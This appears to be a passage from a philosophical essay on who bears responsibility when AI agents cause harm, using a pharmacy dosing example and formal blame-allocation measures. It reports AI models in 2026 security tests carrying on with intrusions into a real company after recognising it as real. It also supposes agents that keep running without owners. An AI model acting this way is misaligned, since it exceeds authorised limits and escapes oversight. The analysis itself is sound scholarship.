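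The hardest case is an agent with no identifiable owner. An AI agent might earn money online, rent its own servers and keep running after the person who started it has died. Its only link to its developer would be its origin. Several such agents could share information, pursue a common goal and settle disagreements by voting, and so form a group agent with no people in it. By Storrs-Fox's argument, that group could not be culpable unless the agents had acquired a grasp of morality themselves, because the group would have no other source for it.

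*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes making AI agents traceable through a legal entity called an "A-corp", which can represent any collection of them. Victims could trace an A-corp to a responsible human and know whom to sue. But that human and the agents would not automatically form a responsible mixed group, because a person can put her name on a form and never look at what the agents do. The group could be responsible only if she were able to find out what the agents were about to do and stop them.

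### The test intrusions

In the 2026 security tests, Anthropic and its models met almost none of the criteria for a single agent, even though Anthropic was running its own models for its own purposes, as with the internal coding agents. Information did not flow in either direction, since Anthropic's prompt was wrong about the internet and its staff didn't see what the models discovered. If Claude Opus 4.7 had been part of Anthropic's mind, we would have to say Anthropic knew during the run that the model's target was a real company. That seems wrong, because the model's discovery wasn't available to anyone deciding whether to continue the test.

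Their goals also differed, since Anthropic wanted to measure the models and the models were trying to complete the exercise. A student sitting an exam isn't carrying out the examiners' project in the way that the examiners' secretary is. There was also no decision structure that included the models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort a task, it had nobody to contact, whereas an employee would have.

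So the intrusions were probably not Anthropic's own acts in the way that releasing a model is. Anthropic's act was to run dangerous tests without making sure that the environment was sealed and without anyone watching closely enough to notice the intrusions. Its staff chose to run the tests this way, and moral judgment could have influenced those choices.

Diamantis, by contrast, suggests on Oxford Law Blogs that a corporation that uses algorithms in employees' roles should count as having the same mental states as one whose employees behave in the same way. If Anthropic had hired human testers who carried on after recognising that a target was a real company, many people would say that Anthropic had broken into it. Diamantis's rule may be sensible for lawsuits, but part of the moral blame in the human case would belong to the testers, who should have known better. We can't assume that the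 models can bear that share, and shifting it to Anthropic would mean blaming the company for a decision that none of its people made or knew about.

Even someone who counts the models as members has to ask whether Anthropic could have applied its moral understanding to the intrusions. If that requires a person at the controls, it could not, and Storrs-Fox's argument would excuse it for the intrusions themselves. But the runs were long enough for someone at Anthropic to step in, had anyone been reading the logs. It seems fairer to say that Anthropic had the capacity and did not use it, like a night watchman who chose not to do his rounds because he thought the building was locked. That belief makes the failure one of carelessness, and its seriousness depends on how easily Anthropic could have checked whether the belief was true.

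In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He also said that an authorised person should always be able to stop such a model mid-task. Despite the word "insider", the proposal doesn't require the model to be a member of the company, since a company can guard against a contractor in the same way. The safeguard would secure control over the act, but moral judgment would still need a person who knew what the model was doing. During the 2026 tests, nobody at either company knew that there was anything to stop.

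## Accounts that spread responsibility without a group agent

Many AI harms involve several companies with no common decision structure, so no group agent is responsible for the whole harm. Suppose an online pharmacy buys access to a developer's model and pays a contractor to build it into an AI agent that answers customers' questions and sends out their medicines. The agent sends a patient twice her usual dose of a blood thinner and tells her to take it, and she ends up in hospital. Several philosophers think we can work out who is responsible for such a harm without first deciding whether any of the companies is an agent in its own right.

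Writers on responsibility gaps often talk past one another because they start from different ideas of what responsibility is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon sort the field by a question that goes back to a 1962 paper by the philosopher P. F. Strawson. On one view, facts about a person, such as how much control she had, settle whether she is responsible, and our resentment is at best a good guide to those facts. On the other view, our practices of holding people responsible are what make them responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who takes the second view and also believes in responsibility gaps. That is understandable, because people can change their practices to suit new machines, though not however they like. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them, so defenders of the second view usually add that the reaction has to be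 fitting.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to find anyone responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites her for the danger that responsibility for AI agents becomes "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

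In the pharmacy case, perhaps the developer trained the model on some out-of-date dosage tables, the contractor left out a check for unusual quantities, and the pharmacist meant to read the orders was covering two shifts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that the instructions also have several sources, since a system prompt, a user's request, the model's own output and the results of its tools can all shape what an agent does. The problem gets worse when agents trigger one another's behaviour, because responsibility then spreads across owners, users and designers, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out. People tend to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but the agents do not reliably behave as if accountable to that owner.

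On this account, each person answers for her own contribution, and perhaps nobody answers for the patient's injury as a whole. Better records would solve this when the only problem is missing evidence, but sometimes we know exactly what everyone did and their combined responsibility still doesn't cover the whole injury. Da Silva mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example, in which individuals were responsible for the crash but, on leading theories, their joint responsibility did not cover all the harm.

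The main weakness of the many-hands account is that it describes a difficulty without resolving it. It can also make the people involved look more alike than they are. A manager who arranges the work so that nobody sees a whole order has done something quite different from the tired pharmacist, even if both contributed to the same outcome.

### Responsibility across a network

Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) deals with harms that arise when many morally neutral acts combine. By default, Floridi assigns full responsibility to every person, program or team whose actions helped to cause the harm, whatever they intended, though a party may be able to overturn that default. He borrows the idea from how neural networks are trained, where the error in the final output travels back through the network and every part adjusts. If the pharmacy, the contractor and the developer all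 know that they will be held responsible for a wrong dose, each has a reason to prevent the next one.

This makes good sense as a way of improving a system, but it is less convincing as an account of what anyone deserves. Suppose the pharmacist had warned her manager about the agent twice and the manager had ignored her. Floridi's default treats them the same until someone shows otherwise. It also counts the AI agent as responsible, although the only consequence for the agent is that someone will alter it.

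The philosopher Hyungrae Noh took up Floridi's approach in the journal *Topoi* in November 2025. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, Noh thinks theories based on human psychology make it practically impossible to hold either AI systems or people responsible for unforeseeable harm. Floridi's theory replaces blame with a duty to monitor and modify AI systems to stop them from doing harm, and to disconnect or delete them if necessary. Programmers, developers, users and AI systems with enough autonomy share this duty.

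Noh accepts that an autonomous agent doesn't understand the moral significance of its actions, so it is odd to give it a duty. The proposal is easier to accept as a demand on designers, who could build the pharmacy's agent to shut itself down when its orders start to look strange. The duty also mostly concerns the future. Disconnecting the agent protects other patients, but the patient in hospital still doesn't know who owes her an explanation. Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* describes a shared responsibility that also mostly concerns the future, which is to examine whether the development and use of AI, and the norms that guide them, are just.

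### The person in charge

It may seem more natural to hold whoever was in charge responsible. Sven Nyholm suggested in 2017 that we think of automated systems as collaborating with people, under a person's supervision and authority. The supervisor then answers for what the system does, much as a senior colleague answers for a junior one. Nyholm conceded that this was not a fully worked-out theory. Köhler doubts that people really collaborate with AI systems rather than merely use them, but this may not matter much here, since a person can be in charge of a tool as well as of a colleague.

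More importantly, several people can be in charge of different things. The pharmacy sets the agent's goals, but the developer can change the underlying model or switch it off, and neither can overrule the other on everything. An account that gives responsibility to the person in charge therefore needs to define being in charge.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a definition. He imagines an autonomous drone whose commander orders it to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. It bombs soldiers who have indicated that they want to surrender. The usual argument for a responsibility gap is that the commander had no control over the bombing, because the drone chose the target. Himmelreich replies that a person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

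1. there is an order she can give, such that
2. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

The commander lacks this kind of control over the particular bombing. In a slightly different situation, perhaps with better light, the same order would have led the drone to leave those soldiers alone. But the definition also applies to outcomes described more loosely, such as "the drone hits only legitimate targets or it hits somebody it shouldn't". That outcome follows whenever she deploys the drone and never when she doesn't. So she controls whether people in the region face the risk, provided she had a real choice about deploying it. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to partly ground her responsibility, and he leaves aside what she knew.

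By this definition, the manager who switched on the pharmacy's agent controlled whether patients ran the risk of a wrong dose. It is less clear whether the developer did. If the pharmacy would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival, its patients would have faced much the same risk anyway, and the third condition fails. That doesn't excuse the developer, because Himmelreich presents his conditions as sufficient for control, not necessary. But his argument works best for a single commander with a single weapon and is less useful for a competitive market.

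Unequal knowledge also causes problems. The developer may have test results on dosage errors that the pharmacy's manager has never seen, and it is hard to justify placing most of the blame on someone who accepts a risk without any way to judge its size. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. An article on AIhub similarly warns that the myth of autonomous AI hides the work people do and exposes them to liability.

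Defenders of command can reply that none of this is new. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long series of weapons, from long-range artillery to precision missiles, that have distanced those who use force from those who suffer it. On that view, AI speeds up the trend without fundamentally changing its moral structure. A general who fires at a town beyond the horizon has always had to answer for shells he could not steer. However, he usually knows roughly how far off target a shell can land, whereas a pharmacy manager has no comparable estimate for a model's mistakes.

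### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI does harm, we usually have too many responsible people rather than none. He is concerned with answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify what she did. In his view, someone is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

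Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child despite taking every reasonable care. He would disrespect the parents if he told them that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed, so he owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can still avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

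Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with two people involved with a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up whenever its sensors report a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A larger contribution can make the duty to answer more pressing, but even a small contributor has that duty.

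In another version, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if Dan's settings hadn't done it first. Kiener holds only Dan answerable, because the fault in Carol's system could have caused the harm but didn't. By the same reasoning, the developer that sold the pharmacy its model is answerable even if a rival would have sold the pharmacy a similar one, and the rival is not answerable.

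At the pharmacy, then, the engineers, testers, contractor's staff and manager are probably all answerable to the patient. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because holding so many people answerable is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Critics may object that answering for a harm is much weaker than deserving blame for it, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that missing blame leaves a gap only if blame is needed. Nobody is responsible for how the planets move, for example, and that isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. If everyone involved explains themselves, and blame follows wherever their explanations reveal a fault, he doubts that we need any further blame. This seems right if everyone was careful, but less convincing if many people were each slightly careless. Their answers could all be honest and adequate while the patient's injury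 still looks like a serious wrong that somebody committed.

### Taking responsibility

One way out of the dilemma is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people can make themselves responsible for an AI system's harm just by saying so, as they can give permission just by consenting. Champagne and Tonkens had argued that a military commander can and must accept, ahead of time, liability to blame and punishment for any harm her autonomous weapons cause. Kiener rejects this and defends the milder claim that people can make themselves answerable for the harm, either in advance or afterward.

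The obvious objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility. A passer-by who announced that she was responsible for the wrong dose wouldn't become responsible for it. Kiener's later work on answerability gives him a better reply than he had in 2022. On this account, people in a position to volunteer were already answerable, and by stepping forward they permit others to hold them answerable without unfairly singling them out. Anthropic did roughly this in July 2026 when it approached its repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. It had certainly contributed to the intrusions, and nobody had to argue about whether to start with Anthropic or Irregular.

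Trystan Goetze made a related proposal, which he called "moral entanglement", in 2022. He argued that computing professionals are connected through their role to what their systems do, and should take responsibility for harms that were not their fault. This is a stronger claim than Kiener's about what people *can* do. It needs to be stronger because a party with a lot to lose may prefer to say nothing. A company could also arrange for a junior employee to volunteer, so it matters who is suitably placed to take responsibility. A person with no power to change the system is usually a bad choice.

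### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think it is a mistake to look for someone to fill the responsibility gap. They define this gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet no human being can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.

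The argument works against that definition but not against Himmelreich's. He requires only that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible, which doesn't imply that blame is fitting in the actual case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object separately to comparing the machine to a human, which they call the anthropomorphic mistake. They argue that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult, and that we don't think anything is missing when nobody blames a young child. They are right about the child, but we may still blame the child's parents.

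Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take a similar approach. They distinguish *operators*, who contribute directly to an agent's decisions and actions, from *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make its actions possible. A company has both, but a fully autonomous machine has only enablers. These enablers can be indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is to blame for getting into the car even if he could no longer steer it properly. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that people who see a responsibility gap have often overlooked an enabler or failed to notice that the harm was just an accident.

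We should worry instead about a *control gap*, which exists when an agent's control falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. Moral control involves the abilities to recognise moral reasons in thought and to act on them. In the replays of the UK AI Security Institute's incident, one ability was present without the other, and we can recognise a serious control gap there even if we never agree about who is to blame.

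Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that enablers have a duty to close control gaps, because agents with these gaps expose others to unacceptable risk. They list four methods: making the agent a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, safety engineering and social control. In the pharmacy case, limiting how much medicine the agent can send without a pharmacist's approval would protect future patients better than a theory of who is to blame.

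The difficulty is deciding how much control is enough. A control gap exists when the risk is morally unacceptable for an agent of that type, so we can't use the idea until we know how much risk is acceptable. The developer, the pharmacy and the patient may well give different answers. Suppose everyone later agrees that the pharmacy's agent was too dangerous to use, but nobody could have known this at the time. Then there was a control gap for which nobody is to blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to call the injury an accident.

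### Can a collective fill the gap?

All these accounts spread responsibility among individuals or, at most, among firms. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Isaac Taylor considers whether a group of people could be responsible for an AI system's harm even though no individual is. He reviews existing philosophical models of collective responsibility and concludes that they will be of limited use. Either a model does not apply to the case, or the collective responsibility it establishes is not enough to remove the problems people associate with nobody being responsible.

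Both problems can arise in the pharmacy case. A model based on joint action applies only to people with a shared plan, and the developer's engineers have never heard of this pharmacy. Under a looser model, unorganised people might be responsible for failing to organise, like strangers on a beach who could have formed a chain to reach a drowning swimmer. The developer, the contractor and the pharmacy could have agreed on who would test the dosages, but failing to agree on this is a much smaller wrong than poisoning someone. It is better to hold a group agent responsible where one exists, but no group agent includes all three firms.

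Wood (2024) replied that the debate overlooks how armies work, and that however autonomous a weapon is, a human being will almost always be ultimately and obviously responsible for deploying it and for everything that follows. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) argued that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. Taylor responded to the 2024 paper in *Responsibility for What?* (2024), and the question in the title is a fair one. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon is plausibly responsible for launching it, but it doesn't follow that she is responsible for everything the weapon does afterwards, in the same way and to the same degree as if she had chosen each target. Wood's 2024 argument also relies on a chain of command, which armies have by design, whereas the pharmacy, the contractor and the developer have only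 contracts.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI doesn't create a new kind of responsibility gap. The supposed gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be a responsible agent, depending on what we think AI systems are. In an extended abstract of the argument (2024), Llorca Albareda claims that if AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them through responsible collective agency. If they are moral agents that can't bear responsibility, or aren't moral agents, the problem of many hands remains. AI is special because it gives people new things to be responsible for, such as large databases and the criteria used in training, and because it is spreading everywhere.

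This usefully corrects the idea that every problem with AI and blame is unprecedented. But the reduction seems to leave out two cases. If a model could be a responsible agent by itself, as List thinks is possible in principle, we could blame it even if no collective were involved. And the puzzle that Matthias raised doesn't need many hands. A lone programmer could train an agent, release it and be unable to predict what it does, and we would still have to ask whether she had enough control to be blamed.

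### How a group-agent view differs in practice

Someone who believes in group agents would treat the pharmacy as a party in its own right, because it sent the medicine through its own systems and for its own business purposes. The pharmacy can be to blame if it has the moral capacity, knowledge and control that blame requires. The developer and the contractor can also be to blame for what they did separately.

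In cases of ordinary negligence, this makes little difference to whom we blame. Suppose the pharmacy's managers knew that nobody had tested the agent on blood thinners and switched it on anyway. On Himmelreich's account, the person who gave the order is responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would blame the managers as enablers, and a group-agent theorist would blame both the managers and the pharmacy. Even if the pharmacy were excused for the dispatch itself on Storrs-Fox's argument, we could still blame it for deciding to switch the agent on.

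The views give different answers when small lapses add up inside one company. Suppose a pharmacy's purchasing team assumed that the safety team had tested the AI agent, and the safety team assumed that purchasing had made the supplier test it. Each assumption was only a little careless. If we consider only individuals, a few people are slightly to blame for a serious injury. If the pharmacy is a group agent, it was badly wrong to let software hand out dangerous drugs with no procedure for checking that anyone had tested it, and the company is more responsible for that failure than any of its staff.

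Suppose the same misunderstanding had arisen between the pharmacy and the developer, as it did between Anthropic and Irregular. A group-agent theorist can blame each firm for not checking, but has no larger agent to blame for the combined failure. The accounts that spread responsibility offer more here. Kiener can hold both firms' staff answerable for the whole injury, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can argue that both firms have a duty to close the control gap between them.

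If everyone was careful and the agent still sent the wrong dose, the patient has nobody to blame on a group-agent view, whereas on Kiener's view dozens of people owe her an answer. But group agency would make it easier for her to deal with so many people, because she can put her questions to the pharmacy. The pharmacy can require its employees to explain what they did, and it can give her a single account and commit to changing its procedures. It can still do this in five years, when the manager who switched the agent on may be working somewhere else.

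## How to measure each party's share

The patient who received the double dose may want to know how much of the blame each company deserves. If so, she seems to be assuming that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that the more the developer takes, the less is left for the pharmacy. This is much less clear for blame than for compensation, which works roughly this way because her losses come to a certain sum and she shouldn't recover it twice.

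Suppose two burglars carry off a safe that neither could have lifted alone. Each is guilty of the whole burglary, and having help doesn't halve his guilt. Kiener says much the same about answerability. Others doubt that we can always divide a group's blame into portions. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, cite the philosopher Cooper's 1968 comparison to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine, so that we can't say how much of it came from any one of them. Björnsson similarly argues that some responsibility is essentially joint, and is more than the overlap of each person's individual responsibility.

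The burglary is good evidence that blame is not a fixed sum. The responsibility shortfall Da Silva describes is consistent with this, because it assumes only a minimum amount of responsibility. A number could still help us compare the parties, and computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate one.

### How much depended on one party

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure a party's responsibility by how close the outcome came to depending on that party alone. A party that did not help cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. For any other party, the degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party.

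Suppose a candidate wins an election 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the score would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6 to 5, *k* is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1. These degrees add up to 6, so Chockler and Halpern are not dividing a fixed sum.

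Their measure gives odd results if we read it as a measure of blame. When a seven-member board votes six to one to release an unsafe model, two directors in the majority would have to switch before any other majority vote became decisive, so each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If the vote had been four to three, each director in the majority would have a degree of 1. A director could therefore cut her own degree by two thirds by persuading two colleagues to vote for the release, even though persuading them would make her conduct worse.

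Backups have a similar effect. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. Suzy's degree of responsibility is only 1/2 because Billy threw too, and Billy's is 0. By the same reasoning, a rival ready to supply an equally faulty model would halve a developer's degree of responsibility for a wrong dose.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it believed or ought to have believed. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Their blame should be equal, but one tenth seems low for someone who willingly joined an unjust execution.

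Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it can miss differences between parties. Suppose that preventing the wrong dose required a warning from the developer, plus either the contractor or the pharmacy to act on it. All three parties have a degree of 1/2, because each belongs to a pair that could have prevented the harm. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out, for a case with the same structure, that the measure ignores that one party belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost, takes this into account and gives the developer 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each.

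### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern start from a formula for a single agent, which Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018:

blameworthiness = *d* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *d* is how much less likely the agent thought the harm would be if it acted differently, and *c* is the extra cost of doing so. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much a given cost reduces blame. If a pharmacist could have cut the chance of a wrong dose by 0.5 at an extra cost of 20, and *N* is 100, her blameworthiness is 0.4. If she had several alternatives, her blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives.

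The formula fails when applied separately to each member of a group. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would change almost nothing. His blameworthiness is therefore close to 0, even though together the fishermen destroyed the lake's fish. Friedenberg and Halpern instead apply the formula to the whole group and account for how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group's blameworthiness is low if the fishermen have no common language, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

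They then divide the group's blameworthiness by the Shapley value. To calculate it, we imagine the parties joining one at a time, credit each with what it adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. The justification rests on three axioms:

- Efficiency: the individual shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Symmetry: swapping the parties' names makes no difference.
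- Strong monotonicity: if a party adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

Young (1985) proved that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions. But one of them, efficiency, fixes the total amount of blame in advance, and Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that Cooper would apparently reject that condition.

In the pharmacy case, let *v* be how far a set of parties could have lowered the chance of harm, leaving aside costs and the contractor. The developer alone could have lowered it by 0.3 with better training, and the pharmacy, as deployer, by 0.1 with spot checks. Together they could have lowered it by 0.8, because the developer could have flagged unusual doses for the pharmacist to check. If the developer joins the set first, it adds 0.3. If it joins second, it adds 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Its share is the average, 0.50.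 The same calculation gives the pharmacy 0.30.

A party's share also depends on what it believed about the others. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven but gets only two. One member who voted no believed that social pressure could have won the others over. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If she had thought pressure less effective, the group's figure would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise to 0.079 because her vote would matter more. This makes sense, because when a team has few good ways to prevent a harm, it matters more that each member does her part.

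### Counting the model as a party

Suppose we count the model as a third party, because it could have queried the dose before sending it. Let *v* be 0.6 for the model alone, 0.8 for the developer and the model, 0.7 for the deployer and the model, and still 0.8 for all three. Of the six possible orders, the developer adds 0.3 in the two where it comes first, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the others. Its share falls from 0.50 to about 0.28. The deployer's share falls to about 0.13, and the model's is about 0.38.

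Why should the developer's share fall when it did exactly what it did before? A defender of the method could answer that if the model could have caught most wrong doses, less depended on the developer's training than we thought. An engineer deciding which safeguard to repair would want to know this.

However, the change looks wrong as a judgment about blame. Suppose a father stops watching his daughter in a swimming pool and she nearly drowns. We then learn that a lifeguard wasn't watching either. If the father was relying on the lifeguard, his lapse was less serious because of what he believed. If he didn't know there was a lifeguard, his blame should stay the same. The Shapley value lowers his share in both cases, because the total is fixed and part of it must go to the lifeguard.

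The method also doesn't check whether the model is fit to be held responsible. If it isn't, 0.38 out of 0.8, almost half the group's blame, falls on nobody. We would have created a responsibility gap by adding a name to the list. The results also depend heavily on whether we treat the model as part of one of the companies:

| How we count the model | Developer | Deployer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
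| As part of the background | 0.50 | 0.30 | none |
| As a separate party | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| As part of the developer | 0.75 | 0.05 | none |
| As part of the deployer | 0.20 | 0.60 | none |

The developer's share ranges from 0.20 to 0.75 although nobody's conduct changes, so we still have to ask which agents there are and which of them can be blamed. We should list only the parties that can be blamed and treat the model's behaviour as part of their circumstances. The developer's share should then include whatever the developer could have achieved by training the model to query strange doses.

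### Can a committee leave nobody responsible?

Researchers have also used formal methods to study whether a decision procedure can produce a harm for which no individual is responsible. In the earlier example, a release committee votes on three conditions and releases a model that every member wanted to hold back. Pettit takes such cases to show that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick".

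Braham and van Hees explain why in a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*. They hold an autonomous person responsible for an outcome if she contributed to it, by the NESS test, and could have done something less likely to contribute. Every member of the release committee could have voted "no" on all three conditions. A void, their name for an outcome for which nobody is responsible, arises only if insincere voting is wrong or if the members had justified but false beliefs that made their votes seem irrelevant. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) confirms that this procedure leaves no void if members may vote insincerely, but shows that some other procedures leave one. It still seems harsh to blame a member for reporting honestly that the model passed its tests.

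Braham and van Hees think responsibility voids are harder to dismiss outside committees. For example, two friends might forget to agree on which of two places to meet, and then guess differently. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had a better option than guessing.

Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees also prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person is a dictator, who can force any outcome she likes. They argue that we should accept fragmentation, and this seems right for AI harms. The developer can be responsible for the model's poor performance on dosages and the pharmacy for letting it send medicine unchecked, and it would be strange to insist that both are responsible for exactly the same things.

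### Dictators, vetoes and overlaps

Several recent papers use a stricter test, on which a party is responsible only if at some point it could have prevented the outcome, whatever the others did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply this test to yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has already happened. They prove that such a procedure leaves no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that it always reaches a point where one party can force either answer. For example, if a dean who could decide a question herself refers it to a committee, she is still responsible for the result. No committee member is, because none can settle the vote alone. The same would be true of an executive who refers a risky release to a committee.

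The theorem forces a choice between gaps and dictators only if someone must be responsible for every "yes" and every "no", and we mostly care about the harmful answer. Suppose the developer and the pharmacy must both approve an AI agent before it goes live. Either can block it, so both are responsible if it does harm, but neither is a dictator because neither can launch it alone. The theorem also applies only when there are two possible answers. If one party rules out one of three options and another chooses between the remaining two, the second party could always have avoided the result, but neither could force whichever of the three they wanted.

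It is dangerous to require both companies' consent to stop the agent, because if neither acts, neither could have stopped it alone. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a real case with this structure. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible by the strict test. Making them decide in turn can close some gaps, but not this one, because a refusal by whoever goes first is final. An AI agent should therefore need every party's consent to start, but only one party's decision to stop.

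Responsibility overlaps when decisions require joint approval, and some of these authors consider that a defect. Naumov and Tao, in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), warn of a "circle of blame" between developers and owners. They prove that two parties who decide in turn can avoid overlap only if one is a dictator, and that with more parties the procedure must be an elected dictatorship.

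Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, instead treat overlapping responsibility as a safeguard. A procedure has "peer *k*-oversight" if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, so with *k* = 2 a single rogue agent can't cause harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it. They prove that if redistributing control over the decisions can achieve this, *k* agents are enough. However, the proof doesn't account for how similar the agents are, and two copies of one model might well make the same mistake.

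Both views of overlap are partly right. In the 2026 test intrusions, Anthropic and Irregular were both responsible by the strict test if checking the network was certain to reveal the open connection. The overlap gave them two chances to prevent the harm, but it helped only if neither assumed the other had checked.

If no party is responsible for a harm, we can ask who is responsible for that gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper. No reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that gap. This is second-order responsibility. If nobody has that either, we can look for third-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* parties each act once in a fixed order and the harm was avoidable, someone is responsible at order *n* or lower.

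The idea fits a manager who never asks anyone to check a test environment, but it fits their factory example less well. Two factories each hold enough waste to kill the fish in a river, and factory A, which decides first, dumps its waste. By the strict test, A isn't responsible for the dead fish, because B could have killed them anyway. A is responsible only for the fact that nobody is responsible for their deaths. But a man who poisons a well isn't excused because his neighbour might have poisoned it later. The strict test is useful for designing approval procedures but too strict for deciding who deserves blame.

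### Knowledge, motive and role

Some of these measures depend on what the parties believed, so someone has to decide which beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either an agent's actual beliefs or the beliefs society thinks it should have had. Anthropic believed that its test network was sealed and that there was almost no chance of an intrusion. If we use that belief, Anthropic could hardly have reduced the chance further, so its blameworthiness was close to 0. The figure could be high if we use the beliefs a more careful company would have had. The disagreement about Anthropic is largely about which beliefs it should have had, and we have to settle that before we can calculate its blameworthiness.

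Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their measure, though they say that answering moral questions requires them. One developer might skip a dosage test because an engineer misread a checklist, and another because its executives expected a bad result and didn't want it on file. Both get the same number if the test would have reduced the risk equally at the same cost and both should have known this.

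The Shapley value also leaves out each party's role. Suppose a customer glances at the label on another patient's parcel and could have spotted the wrong dose as easily as the pharmacist. The Shapley value would give them equal shares, although checking doses was the pharmacist's job. Friedenberg and Halpern recognise that the law also considers how far each party departed from a norm, but leave this to future work. Having a role isn't enough for blame, though. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* adds that the role should be clear, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A pharmacist covering two shifts may have had a clear duty to read every order but no time to do it, in which case we should look at the responsibility of whoever drew up the rota.

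## How the law holds corporations liable

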